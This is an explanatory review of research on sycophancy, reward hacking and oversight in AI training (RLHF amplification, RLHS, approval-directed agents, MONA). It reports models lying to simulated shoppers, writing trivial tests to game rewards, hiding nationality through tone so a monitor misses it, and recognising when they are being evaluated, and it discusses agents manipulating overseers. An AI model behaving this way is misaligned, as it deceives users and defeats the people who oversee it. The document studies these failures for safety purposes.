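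The experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. The omission matters most for the live chats, because nobody had established who was right in those conflicts and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The scenario experiments are better evidence of harm because the supportive reply contradicted a clear human consensus. All three experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not their later behaviour.

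### Measuring sycophancy without rewarding rudeness

If a developer measures sycophancy only by counting how often a model approves of users' actions, a model that condemns everybody gets a perfect score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues dealt with this by checking whether the user was right as well as whether the reply agreed. Another approach is to measure the opposite fault too, so that a model cannot look better just by becoming harsher. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

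Tests can still miss flattery that appears only in real use. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished evaluations from real conversations, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. The therapy chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained behaved badly only when a conversation contained signs of a vulnerable user, so a test needs to include such conversations to detect the behaviour.

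## Why biased feedback is amplified, and how to correct it, 2025–2026

If evaluators slightly prefer flattery, training can produce a chatbot that flatters almost every time. In 2025 and 2026, researchers worked out when this happens and proposed several corrections. Each relies on information missing from the ratings, such as a known fact or a later outcome.

### When training makes flattery more common

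Suppose a chatbot is at first equally likely to agree with a user's false claim or to correct it. If evaluators prefer the agreeable answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, its score under the Bradley–Terry model is 0.41 higher than the correction's. Training with a KL penalty then reweights each answer by exp(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty.

| Pressure | Share of agreeable answers |
|---|---|
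| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

At a pressure of 1, the chatbot agrees as often as evaluators preferred agreement. At higher pressures it exaggerates their preference.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia proved a general rule for such changes. Let g be 1 for an answer that shows some behaviour and 0 for any other answer. Training changes the frequency of the behaviour by

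Cov(g, exp(pressure × score)) / average of exp(pressure × score)

where both parts describe the starting model's answers. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average exponentiated score than the rest. In the example, at a pressure of 1, the exponentiated scores are 1.5 for agreement and 1 for correction. The covariance is 0.125 and the average is 1.25, so agreement rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%.

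The covariance also depends on how often the starting model shows the behaviour. If it agrees a fraction p of the time, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two average exponentiated scores. Shapira and colleagues note that p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that is confident in its own knowledge, which nearly eliminates the effect. This protection weakens as the pressure increases. A chatbot that starts out agreeing 1% of the time agrees 7% of the time at a pressure of 5 and 97% at a pressure of 20.

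Because the rule exponentiates scores, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeable answers score 0 and the tenth, a charming one, scores 2. Corrections then average 1 and agreeable answers 0.2. If the chatbot starts by agreeing half the time, a pressure of 1 reduces agreement to 38%, but a pressure of 5 raises it to 94%, with almost all of it coming from the charming answers. A developer who tested the chatbot only after light training would therefore see sycophancy fall.

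Best-of-N follows a similar rule, but it weights each answer by a power of its percentile rank instead of its exponentiated score. When a program keeps the best of 100 answers, an answer that outscores 99% of the others becomes about 37 times as common as before, while one that outscores 90% almost disappears.

### Where the difference in scores comes from

Shapira and colleagues traced the difference in scores to how evaluators choose between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, the average score favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeable answer in these pairs is positive. If the model fits only roughly, that average must be large enough to outweigh the model's errors.

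Agreeable answers can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose nine in ten agreeable answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the rest are so crude that they win only once in 1,000 comparisons. Agreeable answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.33. Very light training would therefore make agreement slightly rarer. But by a pressure of 1, agreement would have risen from 50% to 57%, because training discards the crude answers and keeps the others.

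Evaluators may prefer answers that agree with the user, whether the user supports or opposes a policy. Balancing the dataset between the two sides would not remove this bias.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers, since that person is likely to share the mistake in it. Some figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues are consistent with this conjecture. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own questions, the preference for agreeable replies rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 points for high-stakes ones. In Anthropic's data, which came from crowdworkers playing the part of users, it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. But the two datasets also differ in their topics and instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence.

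Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human evaluators with an AI judge, but the instructions given to the judge can also affect sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies. They then trained a small Llama model using grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. This effect is modest given how the values were chosen, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

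### A test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement with a mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Public reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters then scored all 128 answers.

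The reward models gave the agreeable answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Challenges such as "Are you sure?" produced slightly more of these cases than tentative suggestions did. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

The researchers then applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model, using the same reward model to pick. Picking from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and rarer on the others. Although the same reward model did the picking, the result shows that a difference measured on one model's answers carries over to another's, so a developer could find risky prompts before training.

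The 30–40% figure is less certain, because the instructions changed the style of the answers as well as their content. An answer written to support the user may also sound warmer and more confident, and a reward model might favour it for that reason. The researchers acknowledge this but did not control for length or tone.

### A penalty on agreement

A developer could offset the bias by lowering the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the 60/40 example, a penalty of 0.41 cancels the difference in scores, and the chatbot goes back to agreeing 50% of the time at any pressure.

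Shapira and colleagues proved that the right penalty for a prompt is

ln(m₁/m₀) / pressure

or zero if that is negative. Here m₁ and m₀ are the average exponentiated scores of agreeable answers and corrections. Of all the policies that agree with the user's mistake no more often than the starting model did, this penalty gives the one closest to ordinary training, as measured by KL divergence. In the example with the charming answers, no penalty is needed at a pressure of 1, but a penalty of 0.54 is needed at a pressure of 5. A developer who trains harder must therefore work out the penalty again.

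The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't reduce existing sycophancy. A chatbot that already agrees with half of its users' mistakes will still do so afterwards. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, because otherwise it would discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right.

The developer therefore needs to know whether the user is wrong and whether the reply agrees. Agreement can be hard to detect because a reply can endorse a mistake by leaving something out. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of agreeable answers and misses the subtlest 10%. With the penalty of 0.41, the chatbot would agree 62% of the time at a pressure of 5 and 87% at a pressure of 10. At the higher pressure, the detector would miss most of the agreeable answers.

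Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a similar attempt, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). Papadatos and Freedman used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to find signs of sycophancy inside a reward model. They subtracted points for those signs, which reduced sycophancy in several open models.

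### Comparing answers with and without pressure

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) included a penalty on agreement as one of five parts of the training reward. They built 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. Each group contained one question and two passages of evidence supporting opposite answers. A model first answered from each passage with no user opinion in the prompt, then answered again while a user claimed some authority and insisted on one of the two answers.

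Most of the reward depended on whether the model gave the same answer under pressure as it had given from the same evidence without pressure. In the budget example, a developer would compare what the chatbot tells a user who hopes the budget works with what it tells a user who expresses no hope either way. The developer can do this without knowing whether the budget works. But if the chatbot misses the arithmetic mistake even without pressure, this training will teach it to give the same wrong answer under pressure.

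An answer that takes no position contradicts nothing, so a model could score moderately well by being vague. The researchers therefore made the agreement penalty count hedging too. They also added a round of ordinary fine-tuning and a stronger KL penalty, because without these the answers had shrunk to under 60 tokens of hedging by step 400. Unlike the penalty Shapira and colleagues propose, their agreement penalty also applies when the evidence supports the user, so the rest of the reward has to outweigh it in those cases.

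Mohsin and colleagues reduced sycophancy in all five models they trained, but much of the evidence comes from measures that closely resemble the training reward. A better test was the set of questions that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023, which suggest a wrong answer in a form that did not appear in training. Sycophancy fell by up to 17 points on those questions.

### When most evaluators are wrong

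A developer might also try to find out which evaluators to trust. In Ghasemi and Crowley's Social MDP, each evaluator has a separate bias. Truthful evaluators have a bias near zero, adversarial ones punish good behavior, and "sycophantic" ones reward whatever the agent already tends to do. This use of "sycophantic" is unusual because the evaluators are flattering the agent. In the experiments, the term covers almost any biased evaluator.

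They first proved what happens if the agent trusts everyone equally. The proof concerns regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best action. A good learning algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of steps, so that its average loss shrinks towards zero. Ghasemi and Crowley showed that an algorithm that achieves this for approval will, over T steps, lose a latent reward of at least

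T × Δ − (a term that grows like √(T ln T))

if the most approved action is not the best one. Δ is the difference in latent reward between those two actions. In the budget example Δ is 1, so after 10,000 conversations the agent has lost at least about 9,700 of a possible 10,000 points, ignoring constants. The agent loses this much because it has learned well which answer people approve of.

The paper overstates its result when it calls this failure a structural inevitability. If 70% of users approve of the correct answer and 60% approve of the agreeable one, the most approved answer is also the best, and the theorem does not apply.

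Dawid and Skene published the best-known statistical method for weighting unreliable judges in 1979. It starts with provisional answers, usually the majority's, and estimates how often each judge matches them. It then gives the more reliable judges more weight, works out the answers again, and repeats until the answers stop changing. This works well when judges err independently, because careful judges then agree with one another more often than careless ones do.

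Suppose that eight of ten people on a panel approve of budgets that contain a certain mistake, and two reject them. Because the majority judges that the budgets work, the method rates the eight as reliable and the two as unreliable. Each repetition confirms this result. The ratings would fit equally well if the two were right and the eight wrong, but nothing in them favours that reading. Taking the median rating fails for the same reason.

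### Checking the evaluators against known facts

Ghasemi and Crowley break the tie with occasional checks against something the agent already knows, which they call an axiom. Their method, Epistemic Source Alignment, works as follows:

1. The agent starts by trusting all evaluators equally.
2. On a random 10% or so of steps, it compares each evaluator's feedback with the known value.
3. It multiplies that evaluator's weight by exp(−η × error), where η sets how fast trust changes, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
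4. It learns from the weighted average of everyone's feedback.

Suppose the panel rates budgets that an accountant has already checked. Eight members give a thumbs-up, worth 1, to a budget that deserves 0, and two give it 0. With η = 0.5, each such budget multiplies each of those eight members' weights by about 0.61 before rescaling. After three such budgets, the eight hold less than half of the total weight, and after twelve, less than 1%.

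The researchers tested this in three simulations with 80% of evaluators biased:

| Task | What the biased evaluators rewarded | What the agent could check |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a 10 × 10 grid to a goal | A "candy" square with no real value | The danger of squares with lava |
| Making a simulated one-legged robot hop | Standing still | Forward progress |
| Choosing among ten options | A worse option | An option's value, with some noise |

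In all three tasks, an agent that averaged the feedback learned what the majority rewarded. Using the median did not help on the grid, and Dawid and Skene's method did no better than plain averaging in the third task. The new method recovered good behaviour each time. In further tests on the third task, Dawid and Skene's method worked best when 20% of evaluators were biased and failed once more than half were.

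### How far the checks can be trusted

On the grid, the evaluators lied about candy, but the agent checked them on lava. Lava squares carried a 50-point penalty, and the biased evaluators reported a loss of 1, so the agent caught them at once. This worked only because the same evaluators were wrong about both. Real people can be reliable about one thing and biased about another. Someone who reports dangerous medical advice accurately may still enjoy hearing that their budget works, and checking them on medical advice would give their opinion on budgets more weight.

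The hopping robot experiment provides weaker evidence than it seems to. The paper describes the check as a test for forward progress, but its list of settings defines the check's signal as the true reward. If the settings are right, the agent received the true reward on about a tenth of its steps. None of the paper's comparison agents learned from the checks alone, so it is unclear how much the human feedback added.

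The theory also requires checks that are right on average. If an accountant overlooks the same mistake as the majority, the two careful panel members lose their influence. Even unbiased checks can leave some bias in place. Ghasemi and Crowley proved that evaluators lose influence if their bias exceeds twice the typical error of a check, and they regard smaller biases as harmless. But if a check is typically off by 0.3, an evaluator with a bias of up to 0.6 may keep their influence, and that bias is enough to reverse the order of two answers worth 1 and 0.5.

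Finally, at least one evaluator has to be truthful. When all the evaluators were biased, every method failed. The paper describes this as failing safely, with trust in everyone falling to zero. But the algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1 after each check, so ten equally biased evaluators would each keep a tenth of the agent's trust. The budget example may be closer to the case where everyone is biased than to the simulations, because if almost everyone overlooks the arithmetic mistake, there is no truthful minority to find.

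### A learner that cannot separate agreement from honesty

The problems discussed so far come from the feedback itself. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent whose model of people is too simple may settle on sycophancy even when people approve of honesty more often. They borrow a framework from economics that describes someone who acts sensibly on a wrong picture of the world.

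Their agent can agree with a mistaken user or correct them. It assumes that if people approve of agreement with probability θ, they approve of honesty with probability 1 − θ. It cannot represent people who like both. The value of θ that best fits its experience is

(share of agreeable answers) × p_S + (share of honest answers) × (1 − p_H)

where p_S and p_H are the true approval rates for agreement and honesty. The agent agrees with users if θ is above one half and corrects them if it is below.

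In one version of the budget example, 70% of users approve of the correct answer and 60% approve of the agreeable one. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval and concludes that correcting users would get only 40%, so it keeps agreeing. Likewise, an agent that always corrects users sees 70% approval, concludes that agreeing would get 30%, and keeps correcting them. An agent that does both moves towards agreeing if it already agrees more than two thirds of the time. An ordinary agent that kept a separate estimate for each answer and tried both often enough would learn to correct users.

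If both approval rates are below half, the agent never settles. With 30% approval for agreement and 40% for honesty, for example, it keeps switching because whichever it tries seems worse than the other. Honesty is the only stable outcome when more than half of users approve of it and fewer than half approve of agreement, so making honesty more popular than agreement is not enough.

Xu and colleagues looked for these patterns in language models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model chose repeatedly between agreeing and correcting, and saw its ten most recent choices and rewards in the prompt. The results matched the theory. The models reliably chose correcting only when it was rewarded more than half the time and agreeing was rewarded less than half the time. When both were rewarded often, the models kept agreeing in some runs. They switched often when both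 were rarely rewarded.

These experiments do not show that the models confuse agreement with honesty, because a player who repeats whatever was just rewarded and switches after a failure would behave in much the same way. The models were also reacting to a short history in the prompt, and their parameters did not change, so the results provide little evidence about what happens in training.

The paper suggests two remedies. A developer can change the rewards until flattery is approved less than half the time, or change what the agent is able to believe. The researchers tested the second in a game where honesty earned 10 points, successful deception earned 100 and getting caught lost 100. Deception has the higher expected score if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. When the instructions said this risk was at least 90%, models almost never deceived, even if deception was never caught.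 When the instructions said it was at most 10%, models deceived nearly every time, even as getting caught became certain. Strong prior beliefs can make a model behave well, but they also make it ignore evidence, and a developer has to choose the right ones.

### Asking for feedback after the consequences

Someone who rates advice right after receiving it has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed asking for the rating later. OpenAI had a similar aim when, after the GPT-4o update, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Real consequences can take months to appear, so Liang and colleagues simulated them.

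In their main test, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants, say, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see what each product offers and the shopper cannot. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the shopper and buying something unsuitable is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the lowest price for such a product divided by the price paid. A large language model played the shopper and rated the service, either straight after the conversation or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 comparisons of each kind:

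| When the simulated shopper gave feedback | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True value to the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After seeing the outcome | 0.41 | +0.18 |

With immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its ratings were nearly perfect, so a developer who compared the two chatbots by rating would have released the worse one. Results were similar for advice on restaurants and online courses.

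The chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating under the second method, because what it tells the shopper is not part of the simulation of how a purchase turns out. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate. When they used the chatbot's own, smaller model as the simulator, the true value was still positive, at 0.12. But the simulation can still be wrong. If the simulator makes the same arithmetic mistake as the user, it will predict that the rent gets paid, and the agreeable answer will still get a good rating.

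The feedback must also come late enough. Liang and colleagues proved that the error from stopping after N steps is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 per day and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 3.1 after 10 days, which guarantees very little, and about 0.05 after 50 days.

A study with 200 people tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained on one kind of simulated feedback. Participants looked for a product with a required feature, asked the chatbot about it, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and everyone gave a second rating.

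| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings did not clearly differ between the two chatbots, but the second ratings did, even though participants had only learned a fact about an imaginary purchase and had not lived with a bad one. The test also suits the method, because one fact is enough to determine whether the advice was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages.

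Training on shopping had a small effect on a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700, and the other version scored 0.667.

### What a developer has to know

These methods require different kinds of outside information, and each would fail in the budget example if that information were missing or wrong:

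| Method | What the developer must supply | What would defeat it in the budget example |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on agreement | Whether the user is wrong and whether the reply agrees | A reply that endorses the budget without saying so |
| Comparison with answers given without pressure | The chatbot's answer to a user with no stated opinion | A chatbot that misses the mistake anyway |
| Trust weights | Known answers for some cases, and evaluators who rate many cases | A panel on which everyone overlooks the mistake |
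| Making flattery unpopular | A way to lower the reward for wrong agreement | Not knowing which agreeable answers are wrong |
| Feedback after the outcome | A real or simulated outcome | A simulator that makes the same mistake |

For household budgets, a spreadsheet could supply most of the known answers. A developer could also use its results directly in the reward and ask people only about tone. Trust weights are more useful when there are too few known answers to train on but enough to test the evaluators.

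None of this helps much with a quarrel between friends, where there may be no known answer and no simulation that anyone would trust. A developer could still test how pressure affects the chatbot's advice by having each friend describe the same quarrel. If the chatbot sides with whoever is asking, it has flattered at least one of them. The test can't show that the advice is good, because the chatbot could give both friends the same bad advice.

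## Should an agent aim at approval itself? Proposals from 2014 to 2026

Some researchers have argued that developers could build an agent that aims at approval itself, as long as the approval comes from someone who has thought hard about the action. This would be an alternative to correcting approval with outside information.

### Doing what an overseer would approve of

In 2014, Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, proposed an agent that aims at approval itself. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, describes a person, Hugh, who oversees an agent, Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur predicts how highly Hugh would rate it if Hugh thought about it for a long time, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

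This differs from training on a thumbs-up button in two ways. First, Arthur goes by the rating Hugh would give after long thought. Most users approve of the agreeable answer about their household budget at a glance, but after an hour with a calculator they would find the mistake and prefer the correction. Second, Arthur does not plan towards outcomes. A chess program normally looks for moves that win, but Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would consider good. Like a TAMER agent, he leaves the long-term planning to the person. He also gains nothing by persuading Hugh today to rate more generously tomorrow, because he chooses each action for its own rating.

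Christiano prefers this design mainly because actions are easier to judge than outcomes. Giving an agent the right goal would require someone to say which futures are good, perhaps over billions of years, while an overseer judging an action needs to know only what the agent knows. *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up on Arbital, gives the example of an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer, Hugh, only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the agent's evidence.

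He also expects mistakes to do less damage. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, which people would probably notice and fix. If Hugh would approve of Arthur shutting down, Arthur shuts down, even if Arthur predicts that he could be more useful staying on.

Arthur's behavior depends heavily on how Hugh rates his actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the better choice and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur risks the bridge to save a few minutes. If Hugh instead gives an unnecessary detour 0.995, the detour's expected rating is 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or slightly more than 0.995. Crossing still has an expected rating of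 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

### Objections to approval-directed agents

Christiano supported the proposal with arguments and ran no experiments. He raised several of the main objections himself.

One objection is that the agent may be less capable. Arthur, the agent, acts only when an action looks good to both him and Hugh, his human overseer, so the weaker judge limits the result. Christiano replied that Hugh's long deliberation is hypothetical, so it can include more time, computers and assistants than anyone could provide for each real decision. Hugh can also judge small steps, such as which lines of play a chess program should explore, and many well-judged small steps may produce better chess than Hugh plays himself. Arthur could then help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

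The overseer may also not understand the action. Christiano has described an AI that defends its design for a particle accelerator with physics that nobody can follow. If people reject every such design, they give up whatever those designs could have achieved. If they build one to see what happens, they are judging outcomes again. He proposes having other AI systems explain the design, but leaves open whether they could explain everything the first AI has taken into account.

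The agent may also manipulate its overseer. If it searches through enough actions, it may find one whose description alone distorts Hugh's judgment, and Christiano notes that some safety researchers consider this problem fatal. He replies that the incentive to manipulate applies only to actions that a person sees. He also argues that if Arthur chose the steps of his own reasoning by approval too, he would not search for flaws in Hugh's judgment, because Hugh would disapprove of the search. A critic answered that Hugh can misjudge a step of reasoning as well, so this only moves the problem from actions to reasoning. Christiano's second argument works best if Hugh, with his assistants, is more capable than whatever generates the proposals.

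Arthur might also develop internal goals of his own to predict Hugh's ratings well. Christiano said the most important follow-up question was probably whether developers can avoid this.

In a later, more practical version, the agent submits a small random share of its actions for review and carries out the rest. A developer could have someone think for an hour about one reply in 10,000, but not about every reply. "On reflection" then means after the reviewer has worked for an hour with some AI assistants, and any mistake that remains goes into the training data.

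### MONA: approval for one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step the agent maximizes

immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the step

and ignores all later rewards. The approval looks ahead, because the overseer judges how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. But it must rest on the overseer's own foresight and not on what happens afterwards.

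The target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps to work. For example, suppose a programming agent first writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them:

| What the agent writes first | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

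Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to write trivial tests because they lead to the higher total. MONA compares only the scores for the tests themselves, so the agent learns to write thorough ones. This works even if the overseer does not realise that trivial tests are a trick, provided the overseer rates them slightly lower.

If the overseer rated trivial and comprehensive tests equally, MONA would give the agent no reason to avoid the trivial ones. Daniel Filan raised this point with David Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, in episode 43 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). Lindner replied that the language model scoring the tests probably had some preference for comprehensive ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought a human judge would be similar.

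Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, so MONA does not prevent sycophancy. The household budget case has this problem, because the agreeable answer gets a thumbs-up in a single step.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with MONA and with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first two, the agent was Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and both methods used the same scores.

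In the first task, programming, the model learned under ordinary training to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on good tests it had not seen. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to be a "bad programmer" at the start so that it had room to improve.

In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion.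 It made better decisions than should have been possible without knowing nationality, and did much worse when the researchers swapped the nationality labels. With MONA, swapping the labels made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without the information.

In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid it, so the monitor did not cause the hiding. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

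The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. Each box earned 1 point. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. The overseer's approval of each step measured how much reward a policy that had learned to push in only one box could be expected to earn from then on. Blocking the camera would not have helped that policy, so it earned the agent no extra approval. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

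The researchers then added random noise to the approval. An agent that looked only one step ahead did worse, but one that looked a few steps further could still do the task without reaching the trick. Lindner told Filan that noise did less harm than he had expected, and that systematic bias could be a bigger problem. The experiment did not test systematic bias.

### When approval depends on results

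How the overseer arrives at the approval matters a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues list six methods, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and looks at the result.
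5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The overseer waits for the real result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

One loan experiment tested something close to the fourth method. A frozen copy of the model made each decision from the rewritten text, and the result determined the approval. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which swayed the frozen copy. The reward hacking therefore returned even though the agent optimised only one step.

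Farquhar and colleagues would keep outcomes out of approval and deal with flattery in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools. This conflicts with the advice of Liang and colleagues, who found that simulated shoppers gave more useful ratings after learning how a purchase had turned out. The two approaches address different failures. Showing a shopper the outcome exposes a false claim made in one conversation. In a long task, an agent may be able to arrange an outcome that looks good, and rating that outcome would reward the agent for doing so.

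Outcomes can also get back into the reward when the overseer imagines them. Filan raised with Lindner an argument Richard Ngo made in 2020. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves because they imagine the finished book selling well, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Lindner agreed that MONA could in principle reward such a plan, but he thought training was unlikely to find it. Filan observed that an overseer who does not foresee the sales has no reason to approve, and one who also foresees the propaganda will refuse. The danger is an overseer who foresees the success but not how it will come about. Lindner considers such cases rare, though he accepted that a prediction market might produce them. Neither had data on how common they are.

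### What MONA costs

MONA agents can't learn good strategies that their overseers don't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. They say such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. Experts would not have played the move, but Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on the judgment of a good amateur and measuring how much better it became than the amateur. This would test Lindner's view that a MONA agent could far surpass its overseer because people are much better at judging ideas than at coming up with them.

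In the experiments, MONA did worse only on the measured reward, and it did better on the real programming task. This is partly because the researchers chose tasks with a flaw to exploit. They presented MONA as preparation for systems that people can no longer check, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes people could still detect and correct.

Lindner also pointed out that ordinary RLHF is close to MONA when people rate single replies. The choice matters more for agents that work for hours. A developer could reward such an agent for the final result of a day's work, or stop it after an hour and ask whether its approach is good. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent could not do catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not undo.

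*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested MONA with an imperfect overseer. In the data that the original researchers had released, ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time and MONA never did. Heath replaced the exact approval with predictions from simple classifiers trained on examples. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely succeeds at the task also has little opportunity to cheat. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

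### When nobody is watching

All these agents have an overseer during training. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, asked what happens when the overseer leaves but the agent goes on learning. They were modelling how children keep their parents' values, and tested the model in simulation.

The agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid with a green square and three obstacles. A simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 points for reaching the square, and it lost 0.045 points for each move forward. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and the agent quickly stopped going to the square. This was because a trip of four moves had earned 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 points, but without the caregiver it lost 0.18, so the best policy was to stay put.

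While the caregiver was there, a second agent learned to predict the caregiver's rewards, in effect building an internal reward model. After the caregiver left, the agent used its predictions as its reward and kept going to the square as reliably as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

A developer could also prevent forgetting by ending training when the caregiver leaves. To compare this with continued learning from the internal model, the researchers trained agents with one obstacle and tested them with five. Agents that kept learning from the model did significantly better than agents that had stopped learning. They did not score significantly differently from agents that still had a caregiver, although with ten runs of each, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

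Internalisation failed when the model was trained on too little data. With a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. Some agents moved in loops that the model wrongly rewarded, much like the virtual dog that stepped back and forth for praise.

The method also worked when the task was to help another player. In another grid, a boulder blocked a second player's path, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that player reached a goal. After the caregiver left, the agent with an internal model kept clearing boulders, while the agent without one stopped. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a real parent would probably praise the child for moving the boulder. Their agent would then have learned to value moving boulders for its own sake, the confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues warn about.

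The simulated caregiver saw everything and never made a mistake, but an agent that internalises a biased evaluator's approval will keep the bias after the evaluator has gone. If it learned from the budget users, it would go on reassuring people even when nobody was there to praise it. The experiments also gave the agent no way to earn approval without behaving well, so they can't show whether it would have cheated after the caregiver left.

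### Approval as a human drive

People often behave well when they are alone. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that this comes largely from an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. In his account, when someone is paying attention to you, their pleasure feels good and their displeasure feels bad, and these feelings spread to situations where you only imagine what they would think. Byrnes proposes a brain circuit that might produce this drive, but the circuit is a hypothesis, and his case for the drive's effects rests on reasoning and everyday examples.

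On this account, one drive produces both norm-following and status-seeking. Someone who returns a lost wallet when no one is watching can feel proud because people they admire would be pleased. The same feeling rewards taking credit, avoiding blame and impressing important people. Which behaviour prevails depends on whom a person admires and what those people value.

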